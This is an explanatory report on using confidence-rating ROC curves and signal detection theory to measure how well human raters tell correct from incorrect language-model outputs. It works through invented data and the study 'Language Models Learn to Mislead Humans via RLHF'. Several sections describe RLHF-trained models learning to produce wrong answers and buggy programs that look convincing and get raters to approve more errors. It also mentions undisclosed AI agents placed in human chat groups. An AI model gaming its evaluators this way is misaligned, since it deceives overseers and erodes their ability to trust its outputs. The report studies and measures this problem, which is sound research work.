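# Confidence-rating ROC curves and the equal-variance assumption in studies of rater accuracy

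## What one approval rate can and cannot show

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a graph of how well a judge separates two kinds of item at every level of strictness, from approving almost nothing to approving almost everything. Radiologists use ROC curves to compare ways of reading scans, and psychologists use them to study memory and perception. In research on human feedback to language models, the judges are raters and the items are correct or incorrect model outputs, such as computer programs or answers with supporting arguments.

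Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and training steers the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. A model trained this way could learn to produce answers that merely look right. To check for this, researchers collect outputs from before and after training, already knowing which are correct, and count the raters' mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that raters in one question-answering setup approved 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0% before. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later reported what they consider major bugs in how that study trained its models, though they did not repeat the human ratings.

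If the ratings themselves are sound, a rise in approvals of incorrect outputs could mean that raters have become worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, or that they have become more willing to approve any output. A team might address the first problem by giving raters more time or better tools for checking, while the second might only require asking them to be stricter.

### Four counts and two rates

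To *approve* an output is to judge it correct. Each output is either correct or incorrect, and each rater either approves or rejects it, so a round of judgements fills a two-by-two table. The invented figures below serve as the worked example from here on. Raters judge 200 correct and 200 incorrect outputs from the model before training, and the same number of each from the model after training.

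| Invented data | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, 200 correct outputs | 110 (hits) | 90 (misses) |
| Before training, 200 incorrect outputs | 20 (false alarms) | 180 (correct rejections) |
| After training, 200 correct outputs | 160 (hits) | 40 (misses) |
| After training, 200 incorrect outputs | 80 (false alarms) | 120 (correct rejections) |

The *hit rate*, H, is the share of correct outputs that raters approve. It was 110/200 = 0.55 before training and 0.80 after. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of incorrect outputs that raters approve. It rose from 0.10 to 0.40. Many AI papers call F the false positive rate. In medicine, H is called "sensitivity", but psychologists use that word for how well a person separates the two kinds of item, regardless of how strict they are. This report calls that ability *discrimination*.

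F means little without H. A rater who rejected every output unread would have a perfect F of zero but would be useless. In the invented data, the rise in F from 0.10 to 0.40 does not by itself show that the raters' judgement got worse, because H rose too.

Overall accuracy is not enough to answer the question either, because it also depends on how strict the raters were and on the mix of correct and incorrect outputs in the sample. The raters judged 290 of 400 outputs correctly before training (72.5%) and 280 of 400 after it (70%), which looks like almost no change.

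### Evidence and a cut-off

Signal detection theory can separate a rater's strictness from the rater's ability to discriminate. According to an earlier version of Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, the theory's first papers, from 1954, grew out of engineering work on signals in noisy channels. Green and Swets summarized the early work in a 1966 text that made the theory a standard tool of psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. A radar operator deciding whether a blip is an aircraft faces much the same problem as a rater deciding whether to approve a plausible-looking program.

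The theory assumes that everything a rater notices about an output (a test that passes, a quotation that looks invented, a step that does not follow) adds up to one number, the strength of the evidence that the output is correct. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, points out that this number varies from one occasion to the next even when the true state of affairs is the same. The number is higher on average for correct outputs, but some correct outputs look dubious and some incorrect ones look excellent. The distributions of this number can be drawn as two bell-shaped curves that overlap in the middle, with the curve for incorrect outputs centred to the left of the curve for correct ones.

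The rater's *cut-off*, which textbooks call the criterion, is the level of evidence on that line that the rater requires before approving. H is the share of the right-hand bell above the cut-off, and F is the share of the left-hand bell above it. If the rater lowers the cut-off, both H and F go up while the bells stay where they are. If the bells move closer together, H and F move towards each other, and moving the cut-off cannot make up for the lost separation.

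The hit rate, H, can be plotted on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate, F, on the horizontal axis. One round of approvals gives one point. As the cut-off for approval moves from strict to lenient, the point moves from the bottom left corner to the top right along a curve called the ROC. If raters cannot discriminate at all, H equals F at every cut-off and the point stays on the diagonal. Better discrimination bends the curve closer to the top left corner.

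### From two rates to d′ and c

We can set the average evidence for incorrect outputs to 0 and the standard deviation of both bells to 1. The average for correct outputs then lies a distance d′ ("d-prime") to the right. If the cut-off is at k, the share of incorrect outputs above it is Φ(−k) and the share of correct outputs above it is Φ(d′ − k), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

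The function z undoes Φ. It takes a proportion and returns a position in standard-deviation units, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is close to 1. Applying it to the two rates gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtract the first from the second and the cut-off drops out:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The usual measure of strictness comes from the sum of the same two terms:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

This equals k − d′/2, the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between the two averages. A positive c is strict and a negative c lenient. (Landy writes c for k itself, so his values differ from these by d′/2.)

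In the invented data, z(0.55) = 0.13 and z(0.10) = −1.28 before training, so d′ = 1.41 and c = 0.58. After training, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.40) = −0.25, so d′ = 1.09 and c is about −0.29. On this reading, the cut-off went from strict to lenient, and discrimination also fell by a little over a fifth.

The shift in the raters' cut-off also explains why accuracy hardly changed. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, raters make the fewest mistakes when the cut-off is at the midpoint, c = 0. At that cut-off, the d′ of 1.41 before training would give 76% right answers, and the d′ of 1.09 after training would give 71%. Before training, the raters were so strict that their accuracy was below the 76% they could have reached. Afterwards their cut-off was closer to the midpoint, which offset about half of the accuracy loss from the lower d′.

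The function z has no finite value at 0 or 1, so a rater who approves no incorrect output has no d′. A common correction, which Landy describes, is to add half a trial to each of the four cells before computing the rates.

A change in c can come from the raters or from the outputs. The evidence scale has no fixed zero, so shifting both bell curves and the cut-off by the same amount leaves every rate the same, as Landy notes of such changes of scale. If training made all outputs, right and wrong, more convincing by an equal amount while the raters kept the same standard, the counts would look just as they would if the outputs had stayed the same and the raters had relaxed their standard. "Readier to approve" has to cover both cases. A fall in d′ also need not mean that the raters have changed. The incorrect outputs may have become harder to tell from the correct ones, which is usually the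 suspicion in a study of RLHF.

### The assumption behind d′

The derivation of d′ relied on the *equal-variance assumption*, that both bell curves have the same standard deviation. Under this assumption, incorrect outputs vary as much as correct ones in how convincing they look, and the two kinds differ only in their averages.

The equal-variance assumption could easily be false for model outputs. Incorrect programs might range from ones that crash at once to ones with a single wrong boundary condition, while the correct ones look much alike. Or the correct programs might vary more, with some easy to read and others so convoluted that a rater can hardly follow them. The tutorial *Unequal Variance* notes that studies of recognition memory consistently find different spreads for studied and new items. In *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, Miyoshi,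 Rahnev and Lau (2026) analysed 11 data sets in which people reported whether a visual target was present. They estimated from confidence ratings that evidence spread about 1.5 times as widely, on average, on target-present trials as on target-absent trials. They also observe that equal variance is a safer assumption when people sort two distinct patterns, such as upward and downward motion. Judging whether an argument is sound doesn't resemble either task very closely, so the spreads are best measured in each study.

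One pair of rates cannot test the equal-variance assumption. The pair provides two numbers, and the equal-variance model has two unknowns, d′ and the cut-off. As Landy explains, each pair therefore maps directly onto one value of d′ and one cut-off. The model thus fits perfectly whatever the data are.

Let the spreads differ, and write *s* for the spread of evidence for incorrect outputs divided by the spread for correct ones. Moving the cut-off by one standard deviation of the incorrect bell changes z(F) by 1 and z(H) by s, so in z units the ROC is a straight line:

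z(H) = a + s·z(F)

Equal variance is the case s = 1, where a is d′. But take any other positive s you like. Setting a = z(H) − s·z(F) at the observed rates puts the line through the observed point. Infinitely many curves pass through it, one for each s, and they part company everywhere else. Here are three that all pass through the invented "before" point, F = 0.10 and H = 0.55:

| s | Which outputs vary more in evidence | Hit rate on the same curve at F = 0.40 |
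|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Correct | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | Neither | 0.88 |
| 1.3 | Incorrect | 0.93 |

After training, the raters had F = 0.40 and H = 0.80. If s is 1, a change of cut-off alone would have given H = 0.88 at that F, so discrimination dropped. If s is 1.3, it dropped more. But if s is 0.7, the new point lies on the old curve, so the raters discriminate as well as before, and the fall in d′ from 1.41 to 1.09 comes entirely from using a formula that assumes s is 1.

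Estimating s from the slope of a line through the "before" and "after" points would be circular. The two points lie on one curve only if discrimination stayed the same, and the study was done to find out whether it did.

The choice of signal also affects s. The formulas here treat a *correct* output as the signal, so approving it is a hit. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) instead frames the task as detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs, so catching an error is a hit. Converting between the two conventions replaces H with 1 − F and F with 1 − H. This leaves d′ unchanged, reverses the sign of c and turns s into 1/s. The curve flips over the line from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the area under it (AUC), which measures discrimination across all cut-offs, stays the same. A slope of 0.7 under one convention is about 1.43 under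 the other, so anyone comparing slopes between papers has to check which convention each one uses.

### What a curve adds

Researchers can get several points from the same raters judging the same set of outputs by asking for confidence ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, for example on a scale from 1 ("surely incorrect") to 5 ("surely correct"). They first count only the 5s as approvals, which gives F and H for a strict standard. They then count the 4s and 5s, then everything from 3 up, and finally everything from 2 up. Each cutoff gives one point, so a single round of ratings on a five-grade scale gives four.

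Four ROC points provide eight numbers, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each point. The equal-variance model has five unknowns (four cut-offs and d′), which leaves three degrees of freedom for testing it. Allowing unequal spreads adds a sixth unknown, s, and still leaves two. The researcher can therefore estimate s and also check whether the points fall near a straight line in z units.

Confidence ratings also make it easier to compare training conditions, because the researcher can use them to estimate the "before" curve instead of guessing where it runs. If no observed point falls exactly at F = 0.40, the researcher can interpolate the curve's height there. In the invented example, the conclusion depends on whether, before training, raters who approved 40% of the incorrect outputs would have approved 80% or 88% of the correct ones.

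## Collecting ratings that can support a curve

A five-step scale can give four ROC points, but only if raters use all five steps and judge enough correct and incorrect outputs. The study by Wen and colleagues is a good example because its raters graded every output, stating their confidence that it was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork judged answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. Ten college students, mainly from computer science and electronic engineering, judged programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

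### The question put to the raters

The scale should run from "surely incorrect" to "surely correct". A common alternative is a Likert scale of general quality, such as 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). A rater might give a 6 to an answer with clear prose and a polite tone while doubting its conclusion. An ROC curve drawn from such scores would show how well ratings of general quality separate correct from incorrect answers, and raters who were trying to find errors might do much better.

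Trust ratings used as a stand-in for "is this a human?" can mostly measure a teammate's manner. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), people worked in small text-chat groups that included undisclosed AI agents, some supportive and others contrarian, and then rated how much they trusted each teammate. Average trust was 5.47 for humans and 5.22 for AI agents, a gap of 0.25. The gap between supportive and contrarian agents was 0.70 (5.57 against 4.87).

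Irrelevant features can influence raters even when the question is precise. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, told students to judge only whether a conclusion necessarily followed from its premises. The students still accepted believable conclusions more readily than unbelievable ones. If a fluent style has the same effect on raters who are asked about correctness, that is a finding about how they judge correctness, and the curve can help show whether style moved their cut-off or reduced their discrimination.

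Wen and colleagues asked raters about correctness in both tasks. In the question-answering task, the rater saw two possible answers, A and B, with a model's argument for one of them, and chose among "A, 100%", "A, 75%", "not sure", "B, 75%" and "B, 100%". To convert these ratings into confidence that the model's output is correct, the researcher has to know which answer the argument supported. If it supported A, a rating of "B, 75%" becomes 25% confidence.

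### Turning a verdict and a confidence level into one scale

Some studies ask for a verdict first and a confidence level second. Trippas and colleagues did this with 76 students, each of whom judged 64 arguments as valid or invalid and then rated their own confidence from 1 to 3. The two answers combine into six ordered steps. In terms of model outputs, they are:

| Verdict | Confidence in the verdict | Step |
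|---|---|---|
| Reject | High | 1 |
| Reject | Moderate | 2 |
| Reject | Low | 3 |
| Approve | Low | 4 |
| Approve | Moderate | 5 |
| Approve | High | 6 |

In the top half of the table, confidence falls as the step number rises, because a confident rejection is the strongest sign that the rater finds the output incorrect. With *m* levels of confidence, an approval at level *j* goes to step *m* + *j* and a rejection at level *j* goes to step *m* + 1 − *j*. This makes 2*m* steps, which give 2*m* − 1 points on the curve, as Maniscalco and Lau (2014) note in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*. Three levels therefore give five points, and the middle one, which counts steps 4 to 6 as approval, uses the rater's verdicts without their confidence.

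The confidence number alone is not enough to build the curve, because it does not order the ratings from incorrect to correct. A rater who is certain that a program works and one who is certain that it fails both answer "3".

### Confidence in the output and confidence in oneself

Maniscalco and Lau distinguish two tasks that confidence ratings can involve. The *type-1* task is to classify the item, which here means judging whether the output is correct. The *type-2* task is to judge whether one's own classification was right. The type-2 hit rate is the share of right verdicts that the rater marks as confident, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong verdicts marked as confident. A reviewer who catches most bugs but is no more confident when right than when wrong does well at type 1 and no better than chance at type 2.

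The six-step scale uses both judgements, so weak type-2 performance can pull down a curve meant to measure type-1 performance. In the invented data, the raters had 110 hits and 20 false alarms before training. If they had tossed a coin to decide whether to call each verdict confident, about 55 of the hits and 10 of the false alarms would have been confident approvals, giving a strict point at F = 0.05 and H = 0.28. The equal-variance curve through the plain verdict's point has H = 0.41 at that F. Adding the unconfident half of the rejections to the approvals gives a lenient point at F = 0.55 and H = 0.78, but the same curve has H = 0.94 at that F.

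The coin-toss points lie on two straight lines that run from the point for the plain verdict to the lower-left and upper-right corners of the graph. The area under these lines is 0.73, compared with 0.84 under the smooth curve, even though the verdicts are identical. If training made the raters' confidence less informative without changing their verdicts, the area under the rating curve would fall.

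Maniscalco and Lau therefore consider it arguably better to compute d′ and c from the verdict alone. But then the researcher can no longer test the equal-variance assumption, which was the main reason for collecting confidence ratings. It seems better to report both, with the plain verdict as one marked point and the full set of ratings as a curve. If the graded ratings themselves will be used as feedback for training, their quality matters regardless of which of the two abilities it comes from.

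A scale that collects the verdict and the confidence in one click, as Wen and colleagues' did, avoids a second question. This may reduce the problem but won't necessarily remove it, because raters may still decide first and grade their confidence afterwards.

### How many steps

With five steps, the ROC points leave three numbers over for testing the equal-variance model and two for testing the model with unequal spreads. Each step more or less changes both by one:

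| Steps | ROC points | Left over, equal spreads | Left over, unequal spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | None (one too few) |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Estimating s, the ratio of the spreads, requires at least three steps on the rating scale, and checking whether the points fall on a straight line in z units requires at least four. Having few steps also lowers the area under a curve drawn by joining the points with straight lines. Researchers can merge neighbouring steps after the study, as Trippas and colleagues point out, but they can't split them.

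Extra confidence levels help only if raters use them. Trippas and colleagues asked their students to use all three levels, but in 12 of 228 model fits the student had still used too few response options for the model to be fitted. They set s to 1 in those cases. This was a reasonable stopgap for their purposes, but a study meant to test the equal-variance assumption would then be assuming equal variance in those cases instead of testing it.

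Pooling the ratings of many people fills the empty steps, but it can put points below the raters' true curve when they use the scale differently. Suppose two raters discriminate equally well, so that both are on the equal-variance curve through the invented "before" point. One uses "75%" strictly and has F = 0.10 and H = 0.55, while the other uses it loosely and has F = 0.40 and H = 0.88. Their average is F = 0.25 and H of about 0.71, but the curve they share has H = 0.77 at that F. The average of two points on a curve that bends this way is always below the curve. Practice items and a written description of each step should help raters use the scale more similarly. Wen and colleagues gave every rater ten practice items, which they also used for screening. They dropped 10 of 45 question-answering raters, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and 10 of 20 programmers,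 so their results describe fairly careful raters.

### An "unsure" option

On a scale of confidence that the output is correct, "unsure" is the middle step. The researcher can draw the curve without treating it specially, because it counts as a rejection at one cut-off and as an approval at the next, more lenient one. A researcher who reports only one approval rate has to count it as one or the other.

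Yan and colleagues offered "human", "AI" and "not sure" as three separate answers, and participants chose "not sure" for 257 of 1,572 judgements, or 16.4%. In that study a hit is an AI teammate judged to be AI. The published hit rate is 217 of 685 and the false-alarm rate 245 of 887, so "not sure" counts as "not AI". Other ways of counting are possible:

| How "not sure" counts | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
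| As "not AI" (published) | 0.317 | 0.276 | 0.12 |
| Left out | 0.377 | 0.331 | 0.12 |
| As "AI" | 0.477 | 0.442 | 0.09 |

Discrimination is close to zero each time, so the main finding of Yan and colleagues does not depend on the choice. The choice does affect strictness, with c falling from 0.54 in the first row to 0.10 in the last for the same answers by the same people.

If "not sure" lies between "human" and "AI", the first and last rows are two points on one ROC. The row that leaves out "not sure" is not on that curve, because its rates include only the judgements where participants chose to answer "human" or "AI". Placing "not sure" in between is an assumption. Participants might choose it after weighing mixed signs, but they might also choose it because a teammate hardly wrote anything. Telling participants that the middle step means "equally likely to be correct or incorrect" removes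 some of this doubt, and adding a separate box for "could not judge" removes more.

Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection. In an additional experiment, they trained models directly on correctness instead of on a stand-in for human approval. The resulting question-answering arguments were generally unconvincing and led raters to choose "unsure". A low approval rate in that experiment could therefore reflect many outputs that raters doubted but had not identified as wrong.

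### Known labels

An ROC curve requires every output to have a label that is independent of the raters. For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues used a data set in which three to five people had determined the right answer with no time limit. For programming, an output counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

Both labels leave out things that raters notice. In the first task, an output with the right answer and an invented quotation is labeled "correct", so a rater who rejects it because of the quotation adds to the misses. In the second task, a program that fails a single test gets the same "incorrect" label as one that fails them all. The incorrect programs printed as examples in the paper pass between 0% and 58.3% of the tests. This range is some reason to expect evidence to vary more for incorrect programs than for correct ones,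 though passing more tests does not always make a program more convincing. In one pair, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the tests but had an easily located error. The program from after training passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the raters wrote.

Mistakes in the labels pull H and F together. If 5% of the outputs in each class of the invented data really belonged to the other class, the observed rates after training would be H = 0.78 and F = 0.42 instead of 0.80 and 0.40, and d′ would drop from 1.09 to 0.97. Before training, it would drop from 1.41 to 1.23. The same error rate lowers d′ more in the better condition, so the difference between conditions looks smaller than it is. Labels that were less accurate for one model's outputs than for the other's would be worse, since they could create a difference where none exists.

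### Enough of both kinds in every condition

Drawing outputs at random can leave too few correct or too few incorrect ones. If a model is right 95% of the time, 250 random outputs will include about a dozen incorrect ones, which a five-step scale would divide into groups of two or three. The number of outputs a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference it is meant to detect, but the smaller class sets the limit. The usual remedy is to sample correct and incorrect outputs separately. H and F are rates within each class, so the mix does not directly affect either. However, raters may change their cut-offs if they notice that nearly everything is correct, so the mix should be the same in each condition.

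Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each task. They chose 200 that the models from before and after training had both answered correctly or both answered incorrectly, balanced between the two. On the other 50, only one model was right. They computed false-alarm rates only on questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise, the trained model's errors might have come from harder questions, and raters could have missed more of them for that reason alone. This restriction left only about 100 questions per task for estimating false-alarm rates. Raters did not know which model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

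### Paying raters for confidence

A bonus for accuracy can encourage careful checking, but it can also discourage raters from using the scale. The programming raters earned the following amounts per judgement:

| Rating | Pay if the verdict is right | Pay if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Let p be the rater's chance of being right. Claiming full confidence pays 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p dollars on average, and claiming 75% pays 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Full confidence pays more whenever p is above 1/6. A rater choosing between two verdicts can always pick the likelier one, so p is never below 1/2. A rater who is guessing can expect $5 from claiming full confidence, $3 from claiming 75%, and $2 from saying they are unsure. Raters who cared only about money would therefore never use the three middle steps, and their ratings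 would give only one ROC point.

Wen and colleagues wrote that their bonus is "not a proper scoring rule", explained that they had wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and warned against reading the ratings as true probabilities. Under a proper scoring rule, raters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. One such rule would pay $8 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one at 100%, $7.50 or $3.50 at 75%, and a flat $6 for "unsure". If p is the rater's probability of being right, the expected payments are 8p, 3.5 + 4p and 6, so "unsure" pays best below p = 0.625, "75%" pays best from there to 0.875, and "100%" pays best above that. The drawback is that this rule gives raters less incentive to check. A rater who checks until certain gets $8 instead of the $6 for checking nothing, while under Wen and colleagues' rule the same effort raises the payment from $5 to $9.

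An ROC depends only on how many outputs of each kind fall at or above each step of the scale, so the ratings don't have to be true probabilities. Replacing the percentages with the numbers 1 to 5 would leave every point where it was. A rater who says "100%" whenever they are 80% sure is overconfident, but this doesn't distort the curve as long as they give weaker evidence a lower step. The ratings do have to be in order and spread over the scale, and the programming bonus discouraged that spread.

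The raters do not seem to have responded fully to the payment incentives. After training, the main increase for incorrect programs was in ratings of "correct" at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that the raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs. In question answering, raters earned $3 for a right judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, whatever their stated confidence. The number of incorrect answers they rated "correct" at 100% confidence increased in that task.

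### What the published ratings allow

Wen and colleagues tested three training setups, two for question answering and one for programming. The two question-answering setups used different reward models, which are programs that predict human ratings and guide the training. One was trained on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the programming setup, the training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

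| Setup | False-alarm rate | Share of wrong verdicts | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The paper also charts the distribution of ratings, but only for incorrect outputs. A reader could use the chart to calculate F at all four cut-offs, but could not calculate H or draw the ROC, because the chart omits the raters' ratings of correct outputs. The paper links to a code repository but does not announce a release of the individual ratings, so it is unclear whether they are public. Ten counts per model, one for each step of the scale for each kind of output, would be enough to draw the curve.

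The totals in the table allow a rough estimate of how H changed at the one cut-off used for approval. Let q be the share of outputs that are correct. The approval rate is qH + (1 − q)F, and the share of wrong verdicts is q(1 − H) + (1 − q)F. Subtracting the second from the first leaves q(2H − 1). Wen and colleagues found that training barely changed q, so any change in this difference must come almost entirely from H. For programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4, so H stayed about the same. In question answering, where q was about one half, H rose by two or three points under the general reward and fell by roughly ten under the task-specific reward.

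If raters had only become more lenient, H would have risen along with F. H barely rose, so these figures suggest a real loss of discrimination at that cut-off, and this inference does not assume equal variances. However, the estimate comes from rounded totals and has no margin of error. The totals also cover a reweighted sample of all 250 questions, whereas the published false-alarm rates cover only the questions that both models got wrong.

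Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a separate objection, about how the outputs were produced. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, appeared in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original study in 2025. They found that the training code cut the reading passages so short that, by another language model's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. In the programming task, the code truncated about 30–35% of the problem descriptions. When a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't check it, training can teach the model little except how to sound right.

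Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repaired the question-answering setup with the general reward, the only one of the three they tried to replicate. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original study had seen no improvement. When they put the truncation back but kept the other changes, the model learned little. However, its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose, which had happened in their rerun of the original code, so the truncation alone may not explain the original result.

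According to the critique, the original authors replied that limited information was part of the design, because people who evaluate model outputs in practice also work with incomplete information. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll answered that the paper never mentioned these limits. This is a fair objection, because a reader would have assumed the setup was ordinary RLHF. It matters for whether normal training produces such misleading outputs, but much less for how raters judged the outputs they saw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll collected no new human ratings, so their work gives no hit rates or false-alarm rates for the repaired model.

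## Building the curve from a table of ratings

Wen and colleagues published only five of the ten counts a curve needs, so the counts below are invented. They replace the earlier invented approvals and rejections, which did not include confidence ratings. Each training condition again has 200 correct and 200 incorrect outputs, and raters now grade each output from 5 ("surely correct") to 1 ("surely incorrect").

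| Invented data | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, correct | 114 | 30 | 19 | 21 | 16 | 200 |
| Before training, incorrect | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 200 |
| After training, correct | 144 | 24 | 13 | 12 | 7 | 200 |
| After training, incorrect | 60 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 200 |

### From counts to points

The first point on the curve counts only the most confident approvals, the 5s. Before training, 30 of the 200 incorrect outputs and 114 of the 200 correct outputs got a 5, so F = 30/200 = 0.15 and H = 114/200 = 0.57. Adding the 4s gives the second point, F = 60/200 = 0.30 and H = 144/200 = 0.72. The next two points come from adding the 3s and then the 2s, and dividing each running total by the total for the class.

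| Ratings counted as approval | F before | H before | F after | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| **4 and 5 (the approval rule)** | **0.30** | **0.72** | **0.50** | **0.84** |
| 3 to 5 | 0.45 | 0.815 | 0.65 | 0.905 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.965 |

An online textbook chapter on radiology, *Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm*, applies the same steps to real data from 60 patients without a disease and 50 with it. From the top rating down, the counts are 1, 2, 8, 19 and 30 for the first group and 22, 12, 5, 6 and 5 for the second. The strictest point is F = 1/60 = 0.017 and H = 22/50 = 0.44, and the most lenient is F = 0.50 and H = 0.90.

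Each of the four boundaries between the steps acts as a cut-off, so k steps give k − 1 points. A fifth sum, of everything rated 1 or higher, would include every output and give F = 1 and H = 1 whatever ratings the raters had given. *Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm* describes such a study as k − 1 yes-or-no studies run at the same time. If they were run one after another, with a stricter instruction each time, raters would see the same items repeatedly and start to remember them. The drawback of a single session is that each rater has to hold several cut-offs steady.

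The points can never move down or to the left as the cut-off becomes more lenient, because each sum adds outputs to the previous one. The slope between two points is the share of all correct outputs that received the added rating, divided by the share of all incorrect outputs that received it. Before training, the slopes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are 3.8, 1.0, 0.63, 0.42 and 0.27. They fall at each step, as they should if a higher rating means that an output is more likely to be correct. If the slope rose at some step, the outputs with that rating would include a greater proportion of correct ones than the outputs rated one step higher. This could happen by chance in a small sample, or because raters misread a label.

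The same ratio can help place a label that has no obvious rank, such as a box for "could not judge". American radiologists grade mammograms on a scale that includes "need additional imaging", and *Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm* describes a dispute over where that category belongs. Barlow and colleagues put it between "probably benign, recommend immediate follow up" and "suspicious finding". The cancer rates supported this order, at 14.5, 32.3 and 165.7 per thousand mammograms. Critics objected that these clinical categories do not measure confidence and should not be used for ROC curves. The chapter supports Barlow and colleagues, partly because their sample was so large. Ordering the labels by their results would be risky with only 400 outputs, because it always produces the largest area the counts allow and so makes chance differences look like discrimination.

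Researchers should choose their approval rule before seeing the ratings and mark its point on the plot. Here the rule counts the top two steps as approval, as it did for Wen and colleagues, so the marked point moves from F = 0.30 and H = 0.72 before training to F = 0.50 and H = 0.84 after it. The strictest point after training coincides with the marked point before training.

### The area under straight lines

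To finish the plot, add the point (0, 0), where a rater approves nothing, and the point (1, 1), where a rater approves everything. Then join all six points with straight lines. *Chapter 5 Empirical AUC*, from the same textbook, calls this the empirical plot, because it assumes nothing about the shape of the evidence distributions. The area under it is the *trapezoidal AUC*. Each pair of neighbouring points marks off a vertical strip, whose area is its width times the average of its two heights. Before training, the strips are:

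| From F | To F | Width | Average height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | (0 + 0.57)/2 = 0.285 | 0.0428 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0.57 + 0.72)/2 = 0.645 | 0.0968 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | (0.72 + 0.815)/2 = 0.7675 | 0.1151 |
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 | (0.815 + 0.92)/2 = 0.8675 | 0.2169 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 | (0.92 + 1)/2 = 0.96 | 0.2880 |

They add up to 0.76 (0.7595 before rounding). The same calculation gives 0.73 after training.

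The area can also be found without a plot. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain that it is the probability that a randomly chosen item of one kind gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen item of the other, with ties counting as half. The 200 correct and 200 incorrect outputs from before training form 40,000 pairs. The correct output has the higher rating in 26,930 pairs, and the ratings are equal in 6,900. Adding half of the ties gives 30,380, and 30,380/40,000 is again 0.7595.

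The ties are also why straight lines usually enclose too little area. On a finer scale, raters who can discriminate would rate the correct output higher in more than half of the pairs that are now tied. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-step scale. The straight lines gave an area of 0.893, and a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911.

Comparisons of average ratings depend on how the steps are numbered. In the invented data, correct outputs are rated 1.43 steps higher on average than incorrect ones before training and 1.13 steps higher after, a drop of about a fifth. If the same answers were numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 instead of 1 to 5, the gap would shrink by less than 1% between the two periods. *Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm* warns against averaging for this reason and treats ratings as ordered labels. Both ways of calculating the area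 use only the order of the ratings.

### Empty steps and rates of 0 or 1

If no output gets a particular rating, the points on either side of that rating coincide and the plot has one point fewer. If only correct outputs get a rating, the line segment for that rating is vertical, and if only incorrect outputs do, it is horizontal. The trapezoidal AUC can still be calculated as usual in all these cases.

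The tests for equal variance require a researcher to convert the rates with z, which has no finite value for a rate of 0. If no incorrect output had got a 5, F at the strictest cut-off would be 0 and could not be converted. The correction described earlier, adding half a trial to each of the four cells, is called the *log-linear rule*. For rating data, it means adding 0.5 to each cumulated count and 1 to each class total. A count of 0 out of 200 becomes 0.5/201 = 0.0025, for which z is −2.81. With only 10 incorrect outputs, a count of 0 would become 0.5/11 = 0.045, for which z is −1.69. The corrected point therefore depends heavily on the number of incorrect outputs, even though the raters made no false alarms in either case.

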